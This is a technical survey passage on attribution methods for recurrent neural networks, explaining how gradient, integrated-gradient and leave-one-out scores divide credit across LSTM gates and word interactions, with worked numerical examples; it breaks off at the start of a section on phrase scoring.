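# Attribution methods for recurrent neural networks: how they treat gates and feature interactions

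## What an LSTM computes and what an attribution score is

An attribution method explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution score. If the network sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the parts are words, and a word's score measures how much it pushed the output up or down. Much of the early work concerned image networks, whose main operation is the weighted sum. Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next, and the most widely used kinds also multiply quantities together within each step. When two words each supply one factor of a product, the result depends on both, so a method needs a rule for dividing the credit between them.

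Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers worked on this problem mainly with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, partly because it was so widely used. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, called it a basic building block of language processing, and Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, called it the de facto recurrent network of the field. Researchers also had a technical reason to study it. The products inside an LSTM lack the summing structure of ordinary layers, so methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer needed new rules for them, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. Transformers, which relate all the words of a text to each other without a step-by-step memory, have since displaced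 the LSTM in most language work, but newer recurrent designs such as Mamba still use multiplicative gates.

### The LSTM, step by step

Each word enters as a vector of numbers, its word vector or embedding; $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$. The network combines it with two vectors from the step before, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$, which is the memory proper. In the notation of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, one step is

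$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
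$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the biases $b$. Both states start at zero, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

A gate is a sigmoid unit whose value multiplies another quantity, the signal, and so controls how much of it passes. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content on offer at step $t$, and the input gate sets how much of it enters the cell. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory survives. Its name is misleading, since a value near 1 keeps the memory and a value near 0 erases it. The output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state, which feeds both the next step and, after the last word $T$, the classifier on top. That classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit $y_c = w_c^\top h_T$, and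 the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y_c)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k)}$$

The first LSTMs of the 1990s had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, later compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. They found that the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state were the most critical components.

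The gated recurrent unit (GRU), described in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), has no separate cell. Its state $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$ is a mixture of the old state and a candidate, and an update gate $z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$ sets the proportions. A reset gate $r_t$, which has the same form but its own weights, multiplies the old state in the candidate, $\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$. When $r_t$ is near 0, the unit behaves as if it were at the first word.

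### Two routes from a word to the output

Substituting the cell equation into itself until the first word gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j .$$

For three words, omitting the $\odot$ signs, this is $c_3 = f_3 f_2\, i_1 g_1 + f_3\, i_2 g_2 + i_3 g_3$, with one term per word. The first word's term travels along the cell state, where every later forget gate shrinks it and the other words' terms are added to it. This path is the additive route. Over ten further words, forget gates of 0.99 leave 90% of the term, while forget gates of 0.9 leave 35%.

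The terms can be read as the contributions of individual words, and Murdoch and Szlam built a scoring method on that reading. Their first scores ignored how the forget gates change a word's content after the LSTM has read the word, and produced many false positives. They then corrected the scores to include these later changes. On a set of questions about films, simple phrase-matching rules extracted with the corrected scores found the right answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for rules from the uncorrected scores.

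But each term depends on more than one word. The first word shapes $h_1$, which enters the gates and the candidate of the second step, so $i_2 g_2$ depends on both words. Through this multiplicative route, the first word affects the output by changing how much another word contributes. The second word also affects the first word's term, because $f_2$ depends on the second word and multiplies that term.

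Levy and colleagues tested how much each part of an LSTM contributes to its performance by simplifying or removing parts. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, the full network had a perplexity of 83.9 (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better). Perplexity was 80.5 when the candidate was a linear function of the current word alone, and 83.3 when the gates, too, depended only on the current word. It rose to 140.9 when the gates were removed and the ordinary recurrence was kept. In English-to-German translation, restricting the gates hurt performance a little more than it did in language modelling, but removing them again did the most damage. Levy and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum in the cell accounts for most of the LSTM's performance.

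Although a weighted sum splits into its terms, that result doesn't make attribution easy, because the weights are products of gates that depend on the words. Even in the simplest of these networks, where no hidden state feeds the gates, a later word still determines gate values that multiply everything the earlier words left in memory.

### Attribution scores and their vocabulary

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a function $F$ that represents the network, an input $x = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$. The attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to the baseline. In a language network, the $x_i$ are the coordinates of the word vectors, often 300 per word, and most methods compute a word's score by adding up the attributions of its coordinates.

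An attribution score always concerns one chosen output. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) describe it as a word's importance for a target class if positive, or against that class if negative. The function $F$ is usually the logit of the target class, as in Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The softmax computes probabilities from only the differences between logits, so a word that adds 1 to the logit of every class gets a positive score for every class without changing any of the probabilities.

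The baseline stands for "no information". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend an input on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero word vectors. An LSTM still performs a step when it receives a zero vector, with gate values set by the biases and the previous hidden state, so a zero vector is not quite the same as no word. Murdoch and colleagues used a sequence of full stops as the baseline in their own LSTM experiments.

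Many methods aim at completeness, the property that the scores account for the whole change from the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

If $F$ is linear, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline, and the contributions sum to the difference between $F$ at the input and $F$ at the baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls this definition of a contribution canonical and notes that nonlinear functions need a new one. For a nonlinear function, completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the inputs.

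A separate problem is saturation, where a unit's output hardly changes as its input changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Gates behave similarly, because the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at an input of 0 but about 0.0025 at −6, where the gate is almost shut. A word that closes a gate and erases the memory it controls can therefore have a gradient close to zero.

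Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the network and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the network reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any summary of a network loses something and a counterexample can always be found.

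Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established criteria. The first checks whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input is slightly disturbed, the second whether the top-scored words alone keep the output high, and the third whether removing those words lowers it. Any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

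Tests that delete words rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which is false for a gated network by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption explicitly but do not endorse it.

### Interactions and the two-word example

The interaction of two inputs is the part of the output that they produce together and neither produces alone:

$$I = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first}) - F(\text{second}) + F(\text{neither}),$$

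where $F(\text{first})$ is the output with the first input in place and the second at its baseline. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, build their account of interactions on this difference. If the second input changes the output by the same amount whether or not the first is there, $I$ is zero. They give negation as the obvious case in language: a sentiment network ought to show an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and if none is detectable the network needs fixing.

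Products are the typical source of interactions, but not the only one. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, which no sum of separate functions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can reproduce. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ and a baseline of zero, the formula gives $0 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -1$. An LSTM's tanh and sigmoid units create interactions in the same way, because each is applied to a sum over the current word and the past. These interactions arise before any multiplication by a gate.

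To see the difficulty with a gate on its own, take a network with a single memory cell that reads two words. It has no input gate, output gate or tanh, and its output is the cell value after the second word. The first word, the signal word, has the input $s = 1$ and writes it into the empty cell. The second, the gate word, has the input $u = -2$, which goes to the forget gate and nowhere else, so it writes nothing. The output is

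$$F(s,u) = s \cdot \sigma(u) = 1 \times \sigma(-2) = 0.119 .$$

With zeros as the baseline, the four cases of the interaction formula are these:

| Words in place | Forget gate at the second step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | σ(−2) = 0.119 | 0.119 |
| signal word only | σ(0) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| gate word only | σ(−2) = 0.119 | 0 |
| neither | σ(0) = 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction is $0.119 - 0.5 - 0 + 0 = -0.381$. If the output is the logit for "positive review", the signal word is evidence for that class, and the gate word removes about three quarters of that evidence.

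The signal word alone produces 0.5, the gate word alone produces 0, and a complete set of scores must add up to 0.119, so the −0.381 from their interaction has to be divided between them. Assigning all of it to the gate word gives 0.5 for the signal word and −0.381 for the gate word. Assigning all of it to the signal word gives 0.119 and 0, which leaves the gate word out of the explanation. An even split gives roughly 0.31 and −0.19. All three add up correctly, but the first indicates strong evidence on both sides, while the second indicates weak evidence on only one.

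The usual axioms don't settle the question either. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Their method gives all the credit to $x_1$, which determines the output because it is smaller. A method from the economics of cost-sharing gives half to each. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

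The size of the interaction also depends on how a word's absence is defined. In the two-word example, replacing the gate word with a zero vector still halves the memory, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If absence meant deleting the word and skipping its step, the cell would keep its full value of 1 and the interaction would be −0.881. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. The same method splits the credit evenly when the baseline is $(0,0)$ and gives all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1,0)$. They consider each answer correct for its own comparison.

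The example is simpler than real negation in two ways. First, a gate multiplies by a number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a signal but cannot reverse its sign. To turn "interesting" into evidence against a film, an LSTM has to use the candidate or another coordinate of the cell. Second, in "not interesting" the word "not" comes first, so it must act through the hidden state on the next step's gates and candidate. When it acts on the input gate, the product has the same form as in the example, with the word order reversed.

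### What a word did here, and what it would do alone

Some of the disagreement over the −0.381 comes from confusing a word's contribution in context, with all the other words present, with its contribution alone. The signal word contributes 0.119 in context and 0.5 alone, while the gate word contributes −0.381 in context and 0 alone. All four numbers are correct, but the in-context contributions sum to −0.262 because they count the interaction twice, and the stand-alone contributions sum to 0.5 because they leave it out.

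In a real sentence, a word's effect can have the opposite sign from the one the network has learned for that word. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting" in a sentence that a network judges negative. Removing "interesting" makes the judgement less negative, so a method that scores words by removing them gives "interesting" a negative score. That score correctly describes what the word did in the sentence, but it is badly misleading about what the network has learned about the word.

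Published methods differ on how much a phrase's score may depend on the words around it. Murdoch and colleagues try to isolate the contribution of a chosen phrase alone, and they count it as a failure when another method gives the word "favorite" a negative or neutral score in "used to be my favorite". Jin and colleagues go further and require a phrase's score to stay the same whatever surrounds it. This is because they calculate the surplus from combining two phrases by subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the combination, which only makes sense if neither part's score already includes the effect of the other.

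## Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient methods score each word in context. They use backpropagation, which computes derivatives from the output back through the network. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, but attribution methods use the derivatives with respect to the word vectors. For each word vector $x_t$, these derivatives form the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}F$, whose entries give the rate at which the output $F$ changes with each coordinate of $x_t$.

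### From a gradient to a score

The simplest way to get one number per word is to take the length of this vector, the gradient norm $\|\nabla_{x_t}F\|$. A length is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Suppose a sentiment network has a single logit $y$ for "positive" and uses $-y$ for "negative". Switching the target class reverses every gradient but leaves its length unchanged, so each word gets the same score for both classes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left absolute gradients out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason.

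The norm is still useful for measuring sensitivity. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to large language models, where it measures the largest shift in a chosen output that a small, fixed-size change to a token's vector can cause. In tests that remove tokens, two of the paper's norm-based scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

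Gradient times input is the dot product of the word vector and its gradient:

$$a_t = x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t}F .$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign, but it also changes the measure from the output's sensitivity to each input to each input's contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so extra money should go into the second investment. But if the investments are \$100,000 and \$1,000, the products are \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first.

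For a linear function like this one, gradient times input is exact. For a curved function it uses the slope at the actual input as if that slope held all the way back to zero. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input instead:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

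Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line from $x'$ to $x$, $F$ depends only on $\alpha$, and its derivative is $\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives $F(x)-F(x')$, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the scores, so the two are equal.

In practice a sum over $m$ points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

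With $m=1$ and a zero baseline, this is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5% for most networks, but an LSTM translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear, needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output and using more steps if they don't.

$F$ can be either the logit or the probability. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) combined this choice with the other two (norm or dot product, single or integrated gradient) and tested the eight resulting variants on LSTMs and GRUs, among other networks. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the difference between the logits, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at $p =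 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same word can score 25 times lower in a review that the network classifies confidently. Murdoch and colleagues used the probability for their gradient-times-input scores.

### What backpropagation does at a gate

Take one product $z = \sigma(a)\,s$, where $s$ is the signal and $a$ is the gate's input before the sigmoid. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s} = \sigma(a), \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial a} = s\,\sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big).$$

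When a gate $\sigma(a)$ multiplies a signal, backpropagation multiplies the signal's gradient by $\sigma(a)$ and the gate's gradient by the signal times the sigmoid's slope. The slope is near zero when the gate is saturated, so almost no gradient reaches the word that controls the gate. If the gate is shut, $\sigma(a)$ is also near zero and the signal loses its gradient too. An explanation based on this gradient therefore gives almost no attribution to either the word that wrote a memory or the word that erased it.

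In an LSTM these factors accumulate over time. For one coordinate of the cell, the direct effect of word $j$ on the final cell state has the gradient

$$\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\Big[\, i_j(1-g_j^2)\,W_g \;+\; g_j\, i_j(1-i_j)\,W_i \;+\; c_{j-1}\, f_j(1-f_j)\,W_f \Big],$$

where each $W$ stands for the row of weights that belongs to that coordinate. The first term comes from the word's effect on the candidate, the second from its effect on the input gate and the third from its effect on the forget gate. The last two contain a sigmoid slope, and the third also contains the old memory $c_{j-1}$, because a forget gate has no effect on an empty cell. All three terms shrink with every later forget gate. On the multiplicative route through the hidden state, the gradient also picks up a recurrent weight matrix and another slope at each step.

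### The two-word example

In the two-word example, $F(s,u) = s\,\sigma(u)$ with $s=1$ and $u=-2$. The gate's value is 0.119 and its slope is $0.119 \times 0.881 = 0.105$. Gradient times input is therefore $1 \times 0.119 = 0.119$ for the signal word and $-2 \times 0.105 = -0.210$ for the gate word. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the input at point $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, -2\alpha)$, and the two scores are

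$$\int_0^1 \sigma(-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.283, \qquad -2\int_0^1 \alpha\,\sigma'(-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.164 .$$

| Method | Signal word | Gate word | Sum (output: 0.119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.224 |
| Gradient times input | 0.119 | −0.210 | −0.091 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.283 | −0.164 | 0.119 |

The gradient norm makes the two words look like similar evidence. Gradient times input gets both signs right, but its scores sum to −0.091, while the output is 0.119. Extrapolating linearly from the input therefore predicts an output of $0.119 + 0.091 = 0.210$ at the baseline, where the true output is 0. Approximating integrated gradients with a sum gives the same total of −0.091 with one step, 0.090 with ten, and a value within 3% of the correct 0.119 with a hundred.

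Integrated gradients divides the interaction of −0.381 fairly evenly. The signal word's score falls by 0.217 from the 0.5 it would have alone, and the gate word gets the other −0.164. This division depends on how far the gate is shut. The gate word's score is most negative, at about −0.17, when $u$ is near −2.5. It is −0.113 at $u=-6$ and only −0.035 at $u=-20$, although a gate at −20 erases the memory almost perfectly. The signal word's score also shrinks, to 0.035. With such a strong gate word, the gate shuts near the start of the path, while the signal is still tiny, so there is little to erase when it shuts. Integration reduces the saturation problem but doesn't remove it. At $u=-6$, gradient times input gives the gate word just −0.015, compared with −0.113 for integrated gradients.

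A different path would give different scores. If the signal word and the gate word are put in one at a time, the whole interaction is assigned to whichever comes second. Every path satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. Others later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that several other sets of axioms do single out the method. Symmetry gives little support for using the straight line with a gate, though. A signal and a gate don't play identical roles, since swapping $s$ and $u$ changes the output, so there is no obvious reason why they should move from the baseline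 at the same pace.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the all-zero vector as a baseline for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input to a text network. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline often pathological because the resulting score doesn't distinguish being important to the network from being different from zero.

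The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores at a gate. Suppose the neutral word in the two-word example were a full stop that set the forget gate's input to 2, leaving the gate mostly open, and the signal's baseline stayed at 0. The baseline output would still be 0 and the scores would still sum to 0.119. But the signal word would now get 0.5 and the gate word −0.381, both much larger in magnitude than with the zero baseline.

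Murdoch and colleagues got reasonable values from integrated gradients on sentiment LSTMs only after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's creators. They used full stops as the baseline and divided the scores in each review by their standard deviation, a step that they note the literature had not mentioned. They still had to exclude about 6% of their sample of Yelp reviews because numerical problems made the scores unusable. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the signs of the scores and the ranking of words within a review, but it loses completeness and puts a review with hardly any evidence on the same scale as one with a lot.

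Some newer networks have a natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to fill in masked words at every position, so that the vector of its mask token comes to represent missing information. Integrated gradients can then start from an input that appeared throughout training. Models that predict each word from the previous ones and ordinary LSTM classifiers have no such input. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average word vector as candidate baselines for a text transformer. All four keep the text's start and end markers in place, so those markers get scores of zero.

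### What lies on the path

Even with a good baseline, the points between the baseline and the real input are a problem. Each word vector there is a blend of the word and the baseline, and generally doesn't correspond to any word. The gates take intermediate values that the real sentence may never produce. In the two-word example, the gate starts half open, at 0.5, and closes as the signal grows. The output rises to about 0.139 partway along the path and then falls to 0.119, so the network responds more strongly to some of the artificial inputs than to the real one. The scores average over all these responses.

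*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that even when the baseline and the input are both physically possible, the path between them can cross regions with no physical meaning, where the model's gradients may be unrealistic. For text, one remedy is to replace the straight line with a path better suited to the separate points that real words occupy in embedding space.

Another is to give less weight to the part of the path near the baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages the scores over many baselines along the original line, and proves that this equals a single integral whose weights grow towards the input. If the baselines are spread evenly, the two-word example gives 0.109 for the signal word and −0.100 for the gate word. These sum to 0.010 instead of 0.119, because the total is now the output minus its average along the path.

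*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) addresses a problem specific to sequences. With a zero baseline, the path scales the whole series down together, which preserves the relations between time steps, so the method never measures the effect of removing one part. *TIMING* keeps randomly chosen segments at their true values, integrates over the rest, and averages over many such choices. Applied to the two-word example in a simpler form, where each word independently has an even chance of staying fixed, this gives 0.201 for the signal word and −0.272 for the gate word. The gate word's score is larger in magnitude than before because, in half of the cases, the signal stays at its full value while the gate closes. This method also loses completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. The two scores sum to −0.071, while the output is 0.119.

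### Vanishing saliency

The product of forget gates in the LSTM gradient suggests that early inputs will get low scores whether or not they mattered. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this with the absolute value of the plain gradient. They argue that, once the terms with recurrent weights have died out, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by

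$$o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t .$$

Along the cell state, the gradient passes through the forget gate at each step but through the output gate and the tanh only once, at the end, so it decays less than it would if all three applied at every step. Forget gates of 0.9 alone still reduce it to 4% of its original size over 30 steps, while gates of 0.99 leave 74%.

For the experiment, they generated series of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, then added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from a block in the other. They trained LSTMs to tell the classes apart and measured the overlap between the gradients and the input values on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested an LSTM with input-cell attention, which lets each step read all earlier inputs directly and so shortens the gradient's path back to them.

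| Steps holding the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The first row is not evidence against the gradient, because an LSTM at chance level has not learned to use the block. The second row is more informative, because the network clearly used the middle steps but the gradients there were very small. However, the overlap measure compares the size of the gradients with input values of around 1, so gradients that are small everywhere lower the overlap even if they are largest in the right place.

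Ismail and colleagues found stronger evidence in brain scans. They trained networks to recognise which task a person was doing from a scan of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, yet more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, whereas removing the inputs that the attention model ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was therefore relying on inputs that its gradients had ranked too low.

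Integrating the gradients does not seem to fix this. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the design to 70 synthetic datasets and ten scoring methods, including integrated gradients, and reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. For LSTMs, masking the inputs that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as masking inputs in random order. Methods that don't use gradients did no better, so vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the 2019 test and again found a bias towards late steps in a normally trained LSTM, but not in one trained with a modified procedure. So the bias depends on what the network learns as well as on the LSTM's equations.

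Jang and colleagues, who tested single-layer GRUs, judged integrated gradients more favourably. They argue that earlier tests penalised methods with signed scores. When a test removes many inputs at once, evidence for and against a class cancels, and the prediction hardly changes even if every removed input mattered. In a network that predicts hospital deaths, masking the 10% of inputs with the largest absolute scores left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. Ranking by signed score, so that inputs pushing the prediction in one direction were masked first, reduced that to 85.5%.

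Their alternative removes inputs one at a time and adds up the absolute changes in the output. After 50 removals on the hospital data, their own method scored 0.366, integrated gradients 0.342, and the best recent method designed for time series 0.204. These scores were measured by replacing removed values with zeros, the same baseline that their method and integrated gradients use. With average values as replacements, the two scored 0.172 and 0.177, a gap smaller than the standard error. The comparison has no random ranking as a control, so it shows that integrated gradients outperforms the recent time-series methods on these networks, but not how much any method improves on chance.

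## Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Gradient methods predict a word's effect from slopes. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, measures the effect by running the network a second time with zeros in place of the word's vector:

$$a_t = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_t = 0).$$

The score is positive if the output falls without the word.

### Removing a word

Researchers had already covered up parts of images in this way when Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. Their score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label,

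$$\frac{\log p(\text{without the word}) - \log p(\text{with it})}{\log p(\text{with it})},$$

averaged over the sentences that contain the word. In an LSTM that read film reviews in both directions, "masterpiece" scored 104, while no word scored above 8.3 in a recurrent network without gates. Li and colleagues suggest that gates make LSTMs better at focusing on sentiment words. But the division makes the score very sensitive to confidence. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 scores about 103, while a fall of nearly the same proportion, from 0.50 to 0.18, scores 1.5. Some of the gap between the networks may therefore reflect how confident they were.

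The division also puts evidence for and against a class on different scales, because the score has no upper limit but can't go below −1. The word "revelatory" got −0.90, close to the lowest possible score, in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which the dataset labels negative.

Omission deletes the word, so the network reads a shorter sentence. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) introduced it for networks trained on image captions. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the final hidden states for the full and the shortened sentence. This measures only how much the state changes, so it has no sign, like the gradient norm. Measuring the change in a logit instead gives a signed score.

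### Which output to measure

Later work mostly drops the division and uses the change in a logit, a probability or a log probability. Suppose there are two classes, and removing a word always cuts the target class's lead over its rival by 2, measured in logits:

| Lead before and after removal | Fall in probability | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 → −1 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
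| −4 → −6 | 0.016 | 1.984 |

As with gradients, using the probability shrinks the word's score whenever the network is confident, whichever class it favours. Using the log probability shrinks the score only when the network favours the target class. The log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, fall by 2 in every row.

The target's own logit has a different weakness. Poerner and colleagues point out that training does little to make a two-class network keep the evidence for each class in that class's own logit. A word can favour "positive" purely by lowering the logit for "negative", and leave-one-out on the "positive" logit would then give the word a score of zero. Using the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

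### Gates as a black box

Leave-one-out runs the network with and without a word and scores the word by the change in output. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need a rule for dividing credit between quantities that are multiplied together, such as a gate and a candidate. The run without the word recomputes every gate, candidate and state from that position onwards. The score therefore includes what the word added to memory, how it changed the stored information about earlier words through the forget gate, and how it affected the network's processing of later words.

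In the two-word example, leave-one-out gives each word its contribution in context, −0.381 for the gate word and 0.119 for the signal word. When the gate saturates at $u=-20$, the gate word still gets −0.5, whereas integrated gradients gave it only −0.035. But the signal word then gets almost exactly zero, because the next word erases the memory of it anyway, so removing it changes almost nothing.

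Because the interaction is counted twice, the original two scores sum to −0.262. For longer sentences, the change from the baseline output splits into one contribution $I(S)$ for each group of words $S$, which is what the group produces jointly beyond what its smaller subgroups produce. A word's leave-one-out score is the sum of $I(S)$ over all groups that contain it. An interaction among three words is therefore counted three times in the total, and completeness fails unless the interactions happen to cancel.

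### When either word is enough

Double counting can also give important words a score of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. Each input alone would produce 1, but their interaction is −1, and leave-one-out includes the full −1 in both scores.

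The tanh on an LSTM's cell state can have the same effect. If two words each add 3 to a cell coordinate, tanh gives 0.99999 with both and 0.995 with one. Leave-one-out then gives each word a score of 0.005, although together they account for nearly the whole value. A long review that praises a film in several places could easily produce this pattern.

Removing several neighbouring words at once is a partial remedy. Poerner and colleagues score a word by averaging the effect of removing every window of $N$ words that contains it. They tested this on documents made of sentences from different Yelp reviews, checking whether the top-scored word came from a review with the predicted label. For an LSTM, widening the window from one word to three raised the success rate from 74% to 93%, compared with 70% for a word chosen at random.

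Wider windows did worse when a single word mattered. In a second test, an LSTM predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, which usually depends on the subject. When single words were replaced with zero vectors, the subject got the top score in 86% of correctly predicted sentences, compared with 71% for three-word windows. Deleting single words gave 79%, and Poerner and colleagues suspect that deletion disrupts the syntax more than a zero vector does.

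### Scoring phrases and interactions

Leave-one-out extends to phrases by setting all the phrase's vectors to zero at once. Murdoch and colleagues used this to measure negation by taking the score of a phrase such as "isn't very interesting" and subtracting the scores of the negation word and the part it negates.

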